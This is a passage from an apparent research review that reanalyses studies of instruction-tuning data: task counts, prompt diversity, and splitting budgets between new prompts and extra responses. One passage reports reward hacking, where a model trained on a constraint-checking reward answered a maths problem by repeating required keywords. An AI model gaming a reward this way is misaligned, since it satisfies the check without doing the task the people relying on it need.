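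On the familiar tasks, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell, though larger models peaked later and declined less. On MMLU, scores rose by a similar amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, and only the smallest model peaked before 1,836 tasks. These results favor stopping at a few hundred training tasks for a developer targeting eight known tasks, and using more to prepare for unknown requests. Longpre and colleagues warn against assuming that adding tasks beyond 1,800 will keep helping without attention to their diversity and quality.

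### Why the number of tasks can mislead

They also trained the three-billion-parameter T5 on several whole collections separately, and the results show why the warning is needed. Super-NaturalInstructions has about 26 times as many tasks as the original FLAN and a similar number of examples, roughly 5 million against 4.4 million. Yet the model trained on it scored 35.6 on MMLU, while the one trained on FLAN scored 41.4. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, they scored 10.4 and 28.1 respectively.

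Part of the reason is probably the form of the prompts. Wang and colleagues saw the reverse problem when they tested T0, which was trained on another benchmark collection, on their own tasks. It scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of a model with no instruction training, and they suspect that its training prompts looked too different from theirs. Super-NaturalInstructions describes each task in a definition that averages 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN. A dataset therefore has to cover a range of prompt styles as well as tasks, and a count of tasks doesn't measure that range. Task counts also aren't comparable across datasets, because each team divided tasks in its own way.

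Existing datasets can supply new tasks. Longpre and colleagues' data include inverted tasks, which give the model the usual answer and ask for the usual input. For instance, a dataset for judging the mood of film reviews can become one for writing film reviews with a given mood. The researchers trained a model without the inverted tasks, then others with different parts of the mixture removed.

| Training data | Eight familiar tasks | MMLU |
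|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 73.8 | 50.3 |
| Without inverted tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 |
| Without balancing the sources | 71.2 | 45.4 |
| Without prompts that contain worked examples | 72.5 | 47.3 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning tasks | 73.3 | 47.5 |

These scores are for test prompts without worked examples. Inverted tasks did not change scores on familiar skills but raised scores on unfamiliar questions by 8.6 points, even though they reuse texts already in the collection. Balancing, which keeps a few large sources from dominating the mixture, raised the latter by 4.9 points. Testing only familiar tasks would have missed most of the benefit of both.

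### LIMA's tests of diversity, quality and quantity

By 2023, developers mainly wanted models that could handle open-ended conversation, which Ouyang and colleagues had found that benchmark tasks cover poorly. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the style and format of a good reply. If so, a small dataset should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human judges tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

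The model could often answer well even when the small dataset contained no similar request. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of the model's answers and rated half of them excellent. They then examined 20 answers to prompts with no related format in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine, and rated 45% of those excellent. The sample is small, but it shows no sharp drop in quality on unfamiliar requests.

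To find out what made the dataset work, they ran three tests on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

The diversity test compared a model trained on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with one trained on 2,000 from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The quality test compared the same Stack Exchange data with 2,000 unfiltered examples from the site, and the model trained on the filtered data scored half a point higher. In the quantity test, enlarging the Stack Exchange dataset in steps, up to sixteen times its original size, produced no improvement.

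Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Stack Exchange and wikiHow may differ in more than diversity. Their own description of the two sources confirms it.

| | Stack Exchange | wikiHow |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of prompt | Questions of many forms | "How to" titles only |
| Range of subjects | 174 communities, from physics to cooking | 19 categories of article |
| Average prompt | About 118 tokens | 12 tokens |
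| Average response | About 526 tokens | 1,811 tokens |

The lengths come from LIMA's main training set, for which the researchers sampled each site in the same way. The wikiHow data covers a range of subjects, since they picked a category at random before picking an article, but its prompts all take a similar form, and so do its responses. The responses are also more than three times as long as those from Stack Exchange. Training cut off any text at 2,048 tokens, so many of the articles probably lost their endings.

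The wikiHow model could therefore have scored badly because it learned to answer every question with a long, sometimes unfinished set of instructions. Too little training text was not the cause, since 2,000 wikiHow responses contain over three times as many tokens as 2,000 from Stack Exchange. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses, the same writer or model would have had to answer both sets of questions, as in *From Macro to Micro*. Without this, the test shows that one source was better than the other, but not that prompt diversity was the reason.

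The quantity test can also be interpreted in more than one way. Every added example was a different question, so the largest dataset had sixteen times as many distinct prompts as the smallest, and this did not help either. The result is evidence against collecting more questions from the same communities, whether that is described as adding volume or adding diversity. If the researchers took the most popular questions first, as they usually did, the larger datasets also contained weaker questions, which could have hidden a small gain.

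The quality test is the best controlled of the three because both datasets came from one site. But the filters removed short, long and first-person answers as well as unpopular ones, so part of the half-point gain may come from more consistent style.

Other models also needed little data. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 1,000 to 60,000 examples. They found that 1,000 to 6,000 examples were enough for good results on both conventional benchmarks and open-ended questions. Mixing textbook-style and open-ended examples gave the best results across the two kinds of test, as one would expect if each style of data prepares a model for a different style of question.

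### Adding general requests to code data

Zhang and colleagues followed their string-rewriting experiments with tests on real data. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a pretrained code model with 6.7 billion parameters, on datasets of 20,000 examples each. The first dataset contained only programming exercises. In the others, they replaced up to a quarter of the exercises with general requests from Alpaca. They scored each fine-tuned model by its average on two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and a stricter version of each.

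| General requests among 20,000 examples | Average coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 |

A model trained on 75,000 programming exercises scored 66.4. Replacing 2,000 exercises with general requests therefore raised the coding score at least as much as adding 55,000 more exercises. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to practice in understanding requests written in ordinary language, which a coding test also requires. When too many exercises are replaced, the loss of coding practice outweighs this benefit.

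A small share of general data also worked best in the other runs. With CodeQwen, another pretrained code model, 2,000 Alpaca requests in a dataset of 20,000 raised the average from 65.4 to 68.1, but 4,000 raised it only to 66.0. In a dataset of 75,000 examples, DeepSeek-Coder scored highest, at 68.4, when 2,500 were general, half from Alpaca and half from a collection of worked reasoning. With 15,000 general examples, split the same way, it scored 65.9, which was lower than with code alone.

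All these differences are small and need cautious interpretation. The model trained on 20,000 code-only examples solved 102 of HumanEval's 164 problems, while the one trained on the best mixture of the same size solved 112 but scored slightly lower on MBPP (75.4 versus 75.7). Most of the improvement thus comes from ten HumanEval problems and their stricter versions. Zhang and colleagues also compared all the mixtures of a given size with the same code-only score, so an unusually low score from one run could have made every mixture look good.

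A little general data helped with both models and at both sizes, though, and an unlucky run is less likely to have happened three times, so the benefit is probably real. The evidence that 20,000 mixed examples are better than 75,000 code examples is weaker. The models trained on those two sets differ by three problems on HumanEval and are level on MBPP.

### Where the gain in general-purpose training comes from

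The same team reported a much larger effect for a general assistant. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraInteract, a dataset of multi-step problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and compared it with mixtures in which OpenOrca or Alpaca supplied a broader range of requests. They tested the models on coding, mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and IFEval.

Increasing the number of UltraInteract examples from 20,000 to 80,000 raised the overall average from 39.1 to 41.7. Keeping the total at 20,000 but taking half the examples from OpenOrca raised it from 39.1 to 44.9, a gain more than twice as large. The separate scores for IFEval and for the other tests, however, show a different pattern.

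| Training data | Total examples | All tests | IFEval | All tests except IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract only | 20,000 | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| Half OpenOrca | 20,000 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| Half Alpaca | 20,000 | 44.8 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| UltraInteract only | 40,000 | 41.0 | 24.0 | 50.3 |
| UltraInteract only | 60,000 | 40.4 | 22.0 | 50.4 |
| UltraInteract only | 80,000 | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
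| One quarter OpenOrca | 80,000 | 45.9 | 42.3 | 51.2 |
| One quarter Alpaca | 80,000 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 50.8 |

With IFEval excluded, the model trained on the narrow dataset of 80,000 examples scored 51.6, and models trained on the four mixtures of that size scored between 50.5 and 51.9. At this size, breadth made a clear difference only on IFEval. At 20,000 examples, part of the benefit remained without IFEval. The model trained on the half-Alpaca mixture scored 4.2 points higher on the other tests than the one trained on the narrow dataset, and matched the one trained on 80,000 narrow examples.

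The narrow models scored between 22 and 25 on IFEval however many mathematics problems they trained on, presumably because such problems seldom specify the format of the answer, such as three paragraphs without commas. Training on more problems did improve performance on what the data covered, with the average on the other tests rising by 4.4 points between 20,000 and 80,000 examples. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial tasks, too, adding examples did not teach models a behaviour that none of the examples required.

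No fixed weight for IFEval exactly reproduces the published overall averages from the other two columns, so the size of IFEval's contribution is uncertain. This hardly affects the conclusion because the IFEval scores are far apart.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that for general-purpose models, the benefit of adding domains outweighs the loss of task-specific data, whatever the data budget. Their overall averages support this, but only when IFEval is included. At 60,000 examples, replacing a third of the UltraInteract examples with Alpaca examples lowered the average on the other tests from 50.4 to 47.9.

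The source of the added data also mattered. With 20,000 examples from each, OpenOrca raised IFEval scores by about 19 points and Alpaca raised them by about 11. The two sources differ in both prompts and responses, so OpenOrca's larger gain may have come from a better range of requests, better answers or both.

### Training on more kinds of constraint

Adding examples of a behaviour that IFEval tests can fill a gap in narrow data, but it also lets a model practise exactly what is on the test. IFEval uses only 25 kinds of constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences or a required keyword. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second test, IFBench, with 58 new kinds, one of which requires twice as many statements as questions. In mid-2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval, whereas GPT-4.1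 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but they also chose constraints for their difficulty, so the two scores would have differed to some extent anyway.

They then wrote another 29 kinds of constraint for training, each with a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. The data contain no responses to imitate, so changing the prompts does not bring in another writer's style, as it did in LIMA and in Zhang and colleagues' mixtures.

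The main model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. After training on the new constraints and IFEval's, it improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Part of that gain may come from more training on following constraints in general, so Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the number of constraint types. Each of these runs included all 29 new types and between 5 and 25 of IFEval's.

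Scores on IFEval were highest when the training data included all 25 of its own constraints, but scores on IFBench depended much less on how many of them were included. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that a larger and more varied set of constraints helps generalisation. This experiment gives that conclusion little support, because going from 34 kinds of constraint to 54 mostly improved scores on constraints the model had been trained on. Either the first 34 already covered most of what IFBench requires, or the other 20 were too similar to add much. A comparison that started from one or two kinds would have been more informative.

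Other runs by the same team suggest which kinds of breadth help. The team removed one category of constraint at a time from the training data and tested on IFEval. Removing length or keyword constraints hurt performance most, while removing capital-letter or formatting constraints made almost no difference. The model could apparently work out some categories from the others, but not all.

They also changed the numbers inside the constraints. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as an exact match, and often better. Training with up to five or six constraints in one prompt also improved scores, even though the test prompts never contained more than three. None of these changes adds a new kind of constraint, so counting kinds would not capture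 them, just as counting rules did not capture the effect of varied strings in the rewriting experiments.

Training on only five kinds of constraint can produce some transfer to other kinds. The training data in *VerIF* (2025) covered only length, keywords, format, content and style. Reinforcement learning on it improved results in most IFEval categories, including some outside the five, though the gains were larger for the categories in the training data. IFEval's constraints are quite ordinary, which may be why training on so few kinds transferred better to it than to IFBench.

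Training on constraints also lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 21.3. The wide range of constraints did not prevent this drop, because the reward covered only one aspect of a good answer. In one case, a model had to solve a problem about the price of flowers and include certain words, and it responded with little more than those words over and over. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score to the result of the program's check, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30.

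### Recent experiments with agents

In 2026, several teams repeated the experiment with agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. They usually measured breadth by the number of environments, which are the programs or simulated settings in which an agent acts. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that scores on a test of tool use rose as the number of training environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85, and describes the returns as diminishing. But the second increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so a smaller gain would be expected. The larger sets probably also contained more training tasks.

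Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, kept the total amount of computation fixed while training agents that work from images on increasingly large subsets of 200 environments. Adding environments did not steadily improve performance, and at some subset sizes it made performance worse.

They then built two versions of the same environments, one with images and one with text descriptions instead. In each version, they compared a single model trained on the whole mixture with separate models, each specialised in one environment. The single model performed 1.3% worse than the specialised models with text and 10.7% worse with images. Some pairs of environments would push the network's weights in opposite directions, and more strongly so with images. Adding a task can therefore undo part of what the model learns from another, as well as take up part of the budget.

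To address this, Zhu and colleagues chose environments by the abilities they require. They had GPT-5 break down agents' attempts into steps, such as identifying a target's position, and arrived at 72 core abilities. They then added environments one at a time, favouring those that added new abilities and avoiding those that resembled or conflicted with earlier choices. Thirty environments covered all 72 abilities, and training on these could give better results than using all 200. The finding comes from agents that read images. The loss with text was small, which suggests that such conflicts would do less harm in ordinary instruction data.

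A robotics experiment shows that the kind of variety in training data can matter a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training with one object in more and more scenes raised success in new scenes by over 30 percentage points with each of two methods. When tested on new objects, both methods at some point did worse than the robot's original policy, and only one recovered as the number of training scenes grew.

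The closest recent match to an instruction dataset is in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026). In each task, an agent has to rebuild a piece of scientific software from examples of its inputs and outputs. Li, Shi and colleagues turned each of 500 software workflows into six tasks by changing the inputs, and fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on records of successful attempts.

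Larger training sets gave higher scores on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of general work at a computer's command line. The score was 47.9 without this training, 50.2 with 750 records, 50.6 with 1,500 and 53.6 with 3,000. The researchers drew these records at random, allowing repeats, from 1,422 different successful attempts. If every attempt was equally likely to be drawn, the set of 1,500 contained about 930 different attempts and the set of 3,000 about 1,250. The larger set therefore had about a third more distinct attempts and also more repetition, and either or both could explain the last gain of three points.

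Whether the attempts succeeded mattered more than the size of the training set. With the number of training tokens held constant, training on records of failed attempts at the same kind of task gave a score of 46.8, below the untrained model's score and almost seven points below the score from training on successful attempts.

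## Experiments that divide a budget between new prompts and more responses

A team can enlarge a dataset by collecting more responses to the prompts it already has. With a budget of 2N responses, it could collect two for each of N prompts or four for each of N/2. Collecting two per prompt covers more requests, while collecting four gives more detail about what makes an answer to each request good or bad.

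The better bargain depends partly on what the team pays for. Here are the two options for a budget of 2,000 responses.

| | 1,000 prompts, two responses each | 500 prompts, four responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to find | 1,000 | 500 |
| Responses to generate | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comparisons needed to rank them | 1,000 | up to 2,500 |
| Preference pairs in the dataset | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Ranking two responses to a prompt yields one pair, and ranking four yields six. For the same total number of responses, a dataset with four per prompt therefore has three times as many pairs as one with two per prompt. The six pairs are not independent, though. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C, so an efficient labeller can rank four responses in at most five comparisons.

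Statistics gives a clear answer to a simpler problem, where the aim is to estimate a quantity from a sample instead of training a model. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the variance of such an estimate from T responses in total, with M for each prompt, as

(M · V_between + V_within) / T

V_between measures how much results vary from prompt to prompt, and V_within how much they vary among responses to the same prompt. The variance is lowest when M is 1, so the best plan is one response to each of as many prompts as possible. This assumes that new prompts cost nothing. If finding a prompt costs c times as much as generating a response, the best number of responses per prompt becomes

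M = √( c · V_within / V_between )

With equal variances and prompts that cost nine times as much as responses, the best plan is three responses per prompt. The formula also gives a higher number of responses per prompt when the available prompts are similar, because V_between is then small. Training a model is a different problem, but the cost and similarity of new prompts matter there too.

### More responses for a conversational assistant

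Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared adding prompts with adding responses on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a public set of conversations, each with one preferred and one rejected reply. They added two more replies to each conversation, using Curie (an early GPT-3 model) and the model trained on the Alpaca dataset. A small reward model then ranked all the replies.

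They fine-tuned two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only the top-ranked response to each prompt. Preference ranking optimisation (PRO) used the whole ranking, training the model to make better responses more likely than worse ones. A larger reward model scored the results. Each row of this table compares datasets with 48,000 responses.

| Model and method | 24,000 prompts, two responses | 16,000 prompts, three responses | 12,000 prompts, four responses |
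|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, supervised | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, supervised | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

With a budget of 6,000 responses, four responses per prompt also beat two in all four cases, by 1.3 to 2.2 points. Three did slightly worse than two for LLaMA-7B at that budget. When GPT-4 compared the LLaMA models' answers directly, it also preferred those from models trained on more responses per prompt.

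Song and colleagues conclude that extra responses help more than extra prompts because a few prompts are enough to bring out abilities the model already has, while comparisons give it a clearer signal of what people prefer. In all four combinations of model and method, 3,000 prompts with four responses each gave a higher score than 24,000 prompts with two. For OPT-1.3B with PRO, the scores were 54.19 and 53.78. The smaller dataset had an eighth of the prompts and a quarter of the responses. It also had fewer pairs to compare, 18,000 against 24,000, which makes their conclusion hard to accept as the full explanation.

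A likely reason is that the datasets with two responses per prompt used only the original replies, while those with four also included replies from Curie and Alpaca. If Alpaca's replies were often better than the originals, the added responses improved the quality of the data as well as its variety.

The results for supervised fine-tuning support this. That method trains only on the top-ranked reply, so a longer ranking gives the ranking model more replies to choose from but gives the trained model no extra comparisons to learn from. If the scores of all replies followed the same normal distribution, the best of two would on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four 1.03. Song and colleagues also say that a longer ranking is more likely to include a reply people would prefer. The gain for supervised fine-tuning therefore comes from better responses to fewer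 prompts, and it doesn't show that variety among responses is worth more than variety among prompts.

The reward model that ranked the replies and the one that scored the results both came from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, so they may share biases that people do not. If so, using one model to choose the best of four replies would raise the score from the other. The GPT-4 comparison makes it less likely that shared biases explain the whole gain.

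Training also ran for 4,000 steps regardless of dataset size. If each step used the same number of prompts, PRO processed twice as many responses per step with four responses per prompt as with two, so the comparison used equal amounts of data but unequal computation.

The experiment was a weak test of the value of new prompts because they came from the same collection as the existing prompts and the test prompts. Song and colleagues point out that a larger sample of such data is more likely to contain duplicates and near-duplicates. With two responses per prompt, going from 12,000 to 24,000 prompts raised OPT-1.3B's score with PRO by one point. Adding 12,000 prompts of a kind the collection lacked might have raised the score more, or not at all, because the test prompts lacked that kind too.

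### Counting word pairs instead of prompts

Song and colleagues suspected that the number of prompts was a poor measure of their diversity, and proposed

d = r · mᵖ

where m is the number of prompts and r is the share of distinct sequences of neighbouring tokens among all such sequences in the dataset. They used sequences of two tokens. The share r falls as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur. The exponent p, which they set to 0.5, makes each added prompt count for less than the one before.

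OPT-1.3B was trained on 24 subsets, with 1,500 to 36,000 prompts and two, three or four responses per prompt. For PRO, a linear fit of reward on d had a mean squared error of 0.000028, compared with 0.00012 for a linear fit on the number of prompts.

The better fit is weak evidence that token sequences matter. Scores rose quickly and then levelled off, as a square root does, so a line based on √m alone might have fitted nearly as well. The comparison was only with a line based on m. Song and colleagues also recommend choosing p by searching for the value that gives the best fit, which makes a good fit more likely.

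A separate experiment kept the total number of prompts the same in both conditions. Starting from 6,000 prompts, the researchers added either 6,000 random ones or 6,000 that shared few token pairs with existing prompts. Selection raised d by about 5%, from 18.86 to 19.75. Scores rose in five of six comparisons, and the average gain across all six was 0.25 points. The largest gain was 0.87 and the only loss was 0.44, so the average gain could easily be noise.

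### More questions for a reward model

Hou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for reward models, using their 11,000 maths questions. One series of datasets used all the questions, with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions each. The other kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the total.

They tested each reward model by best-of-N selection. GLM4-9B-chat, an open model, wrote N answers to every problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The result is the share of picked answers that were correct.

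Adding questions and adding solutions both improved the reward model. At equal dataset size, having more questions always gave a better reward model, and the difference was larger when the model chose from 64 answers than from 4. This makes sense because a larger set gives the model more chances to overrate a wrong answer. With 40 solutions per question, results improved almost linearly with the number of questions. Hou and colleagues advise collecting diverse prompts before extra responses.

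This experiment avoids some problems of the previous one. All the solutions came from models in the GLM family, so there is no obvious reason for the later ones to be better than the first. The labels recorded whether a solution was right, which is a firmer standard than another model's preference. Each solution also had its own label, so four solutions gave four labels rather than six pairs. However, "diversity" here means only the number of questions. The researchers did not compare equally large sets of similar and dissimilar questions, so their result applies to the number of distinct prompts, not the range of subjects.

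Hou and colleagues give different advice for the next stage, when the reward model guides reinforcement learning of the assistant. They had the assistant write 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses to each prompt, and most of the improvement came between one and four. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model and PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the average over five tests was 50.7 before this training, 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average was 53.5 with four and 53.6 with sixteen.

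Adding more prompts improved test scores little at this stage. In a run over more than 200,000 prompts, scores on most reasoning tests rose early and then levelled off, although the reward kept increasing. The researchers therefore recommend a moderate number of good prompts with four or eight responses each. They did not compare more prompts with more responses on a fixed budget here, since a run with sixteen responses per prompt generated sixteen times as many per step as a run with one.

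Testing a reward model, like training one, involves choosing between more prompts and more responses per prompt. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, looked for test sets that best predict how much an assistant loses by training on an imperfect reward model. For a fixed number of examples or a fixed labelling budget, test sets with more responses per prompt gave better predictions. This differs from what the variance formula implies, perhaps because a reward model has to rank many responses to the same prompt, and two responses test only one such comparison. The experiment was also unlikely to favour more prompts, because Wen and colleagues made their imperfect reward models by reversing randomly chosen training labels, which spreads the errors over all kinds of prompt. Real reward models may do much worse on some kinds of prompt than others, and a test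 set with few prompts could miss that.

### More solutions for a reasoning model

Developers often train reasoning models on solutions from a stronger model, called the teacher. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, built seven datasets of maths and coding problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The smallest had 36,000 examples and the largest 2.2 million. They fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model on each dataset and fitted the equation

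accuracy = a · log₂(prompts) + b · log₂(responses per prompt) + constant

after rescaling the two logarithms to have the same spread. The estimates were 4.831 for a and 2.635 for b, and the equation explained 98.9% of the variation in accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding prompts may have a greater effect than adding responses.

The evidence for this is weaker than the close fit suggests. The equation has three free parameters and was fitted to only seven datasets. The first four datasets had one response per prompt, and the fifth increased both prompts and responses per prompt, which makes their effects hard to separate. Because the variables were rescaled, the coefficients compare a typical step in prompts with a typical step in responses across these seven datasets, whereas a team with a fixed budget needs to know what it gains by doubling one and halving the other. Between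 the smallest and largest datasets, the number of prompts grew about elevenfold and responses per prompt about sixfold, so a typical step in prompts was probably larger.

The last two datasets had similar prompts, but the final one had nearly twice as many responses to each. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 41.3 to 49.3. More responses helped a great deal even with hundreds of thousands of prompts, although the total amount of data nearly doubled too. Liu and colleagues recommend adding responses once new prompts become hard to find. Later training can shrink such differences. On AIME 2024, the gap between models trained on the fifth and seventh datasets fell from 6.6 points to 1.6 after both went through reinforcement learning.

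Guha and colleagues held the budget constant at 31,600 examples per dataset, with 1, 4 or 16 answers to each question, so the number of questions fell from 31,600 to 7,900 to 1,975. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers. They also tried removing repeated questions, either exact copies only or close matches as well. These are the scores for the datasets of science questions, averaged over eight tests of maths, coding and science.

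| Repeated questions | One answer each | Four answers each | Sixteen answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact copies removed | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Close matches removed | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.5, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. Using a sixteenth as many questions did not hurt performance. Results for coding questions were similarly close. For maths questions, four answers per question did best and sixteen came second. Guha and colleagues chose sixteen for their final dataset because it let them reach 1.2 million examples from about 75,000 questions.

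*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found that, with a budget of only 50 examples, models trained on 50 problems with one solution each performed about as well as models trained on ten problems with five solutions each.

An extra solution can help by showing another way to solve a problem. *CoScale-RL* (2026) trained a model on 90 combinatorics and probability problems, with one to ten solutions each. Some problems needed several solutions before the model got even one of 16 attempts right. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) likewise found that choosing examples with varied reasoning strategies gave better results than choosing examples with varied questions. Two solutions to one problem can therefore differ more in what a model learns from them than solutions to two similar problems.

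### Mixing sources of questions

When Guha and colleagues mixed many sources of questions, the weaker sources may have hidden any benefit of variety. Their two-source mixtures are a better test because the best two sources in each subject scored almost the same when used alone.

| Subject of the questions | Best source alone | Second-best source alone | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 38.8 | 38.4 | 41.3 |
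| Maths | 38.1 | 37.4 | 34.3 |
| Science | 34.3 | 34.0 | 33.7 |

Mixing helped with coding questions, hurt with maths questions and made no clear difference with science questions. When the researchers retrained on the best source for the mixing experiment, its score changed by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The gain in coding and the loss in maths were both larger, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. Combining two sources of similar quality evidently has no predictable effect.

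The results for the larger maths mixtures are also inconsistent. Going from two sources to eight raised the overall score from 34.3 to 35.8, even though every added source had done worse alone. The maths score fell from 55.9 to 54.8, while the coding score rose from 6.9 to 12.6. More varied maths questions may have helped with coding while slightly hurting maths, but the single best source scored 12.1 on coding, about the same as the mixture of eight.

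### Sixteen queries in place of seventeen thousand

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, took the trade-off to its limit by training on a single maths problem. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes its own answer to a prompt, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a teacher model. One answer of several thousand tokens therefore provides thousands of training signals, and the student writes new answers at every step.

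The student had 1.5 billion parameters and initially averaged 59.1 on three maths tests. After 300 steps with 64 answers each, training on one problem had raised the average to 66.9, compared with 70.8 for training on the full set of about 17,000 problems. Training on sixteen problems from different clusters, formed using embeddings of the problems, matched training on the full set.

They explain this by what they call state coverage. A state is a prompt plus the answer written so far. They sampled states from training on the full dataset, represented each by the teacher's internal activity at that point, and sorted them into 200 clusters. The state coverage of a smaller set of problems is the share of those clusters that the student's answers reach at least once.

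| Training problems | State coverage | Average score after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 66.9 |
| 16 from one group | 76.8% | 69.9 |
| 16 from different groups | 98.9% | 70.9 |
| About 17,000 | 100% | 70.8 |

The two sets of sixteen are a rare case in which the range of prompts changes but the number does not. The more varied set raised coverage by 22 percentage points but the score by only one point, although Fu and colleagues say that both coverage and accuracy improved sharply. Going from one problem to sixteen similar ones added three points to the score but just five percentage points to coverage.

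State coverage is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gain. It counts a cluster as reached after one visit and treats all clusters as equally important. In similar runs, scores varied within a range of about three points after step 300, so a one-point difference could also be due to chance. The evidence that sixteen problems were enough is stronger than the evidence that they had to differ from one another.

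In another experiment, the student trained on a fixed set of answers to one problem, repeated as needed to fill each step. Its score also rose as the number of distinct answers grew from 1 to 4, 16 and 64.

The prompts did not have to contain maths problems. The researchers tried an empty message followed by the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and also nearly 193,000 WildChat prompts, of which about 0.2% concerned maths. Both came within about a point of training on real maths problems. The teacher supplied the maths through its guidance on each token, which was useful whatever the prompt.

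The same method worked with three teachers, one each for maths, coding and instruction following. Training on 16 varied prompts per subject gave an average score of 52.9, compared with 52.8 for the full datasets and 50.1 for one prompt per subject. Each subject had its own teacher, so this doesn't show that a few prompts can make up for missing expertise.

Over 1,000 steps of training on one problem, distillation improved the score by more than twice as much as reinforcement learning from right and wrong answers. Once the student solves a problem on nearly every attempt, nearly all the attempts earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning gains little from comparing them. Distillation can still improve the student because the teacher's probabilities still differ from the student's. The value of another prompt thus depends on how much the training method can still improve the student with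 the prompts it already has.

### Which differences could explain the results

Subject matter alone cannot explain the disagreement. Song and colleagues used conversations and Hou and colleagues used maths, but Guha and colleagues also used maths and found no advantage in having more questions. The number of questions does not explain it either, since the smallest sets in the two maths experiments were similar in size, with about 1,400 and 2,000 questions.

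Whether a team counts prompts, responses or pairs matters when it plans its budget, but it does not reverse the result for conversations. 3,000 prompts with four responses each did better than 24,000 with two, even though the smaller set had fewer prompts, responses and pairs. A more convincing explanation for the result is that the extra responses came from other models. Repeating the experiment with all four responses from one model would test this.

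The two maths experiments differ in what the model had to learn. A fine-tuned model learns to write solutions like its teacher's, and many features of a good solution, such as checking each step, are the same across problems. A reward model has to spot mistakes, which may depend more on the problem. If so, reward models would need more prompts than the assistants they help train. This fits Hou and colleagues' separate advice for the two stages, but nobody in these studies trained a reward model and an assistant on the same data divided in the same ways.

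The experiments also used different numbers of responses per prompt. For the maths reward models, every comparison between datasets of equal size was between 40 solutions per question and 20 or fewer, while the reasoning datasets had at most 16 responses per prompt and the conversations at most four. Extra responses may help more than new prompts up to some number and less beyond it, in which case the findings do not conflict. Testing one to 40 responses per prompt with a single kind of model would show whether there is such a point.

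Distillation differs from the rest because the teacher gives feedback on every token of answers that the student keeps generating afresh. Its sixteen prompts are not a guide for preference data, where each new response needs a new judgement. In all the training experiments that compared prompts with responses, those judgements came from software. Using human judges would change the trade-off, since someone who has read a long conversation can judge a third or fourth reply without rereading it, but may find four similar replies hard to rank. None of these experiments measured whether the time saved would outweigh the less reliable rankings.

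## Studies that correlate diversity measures with model performance

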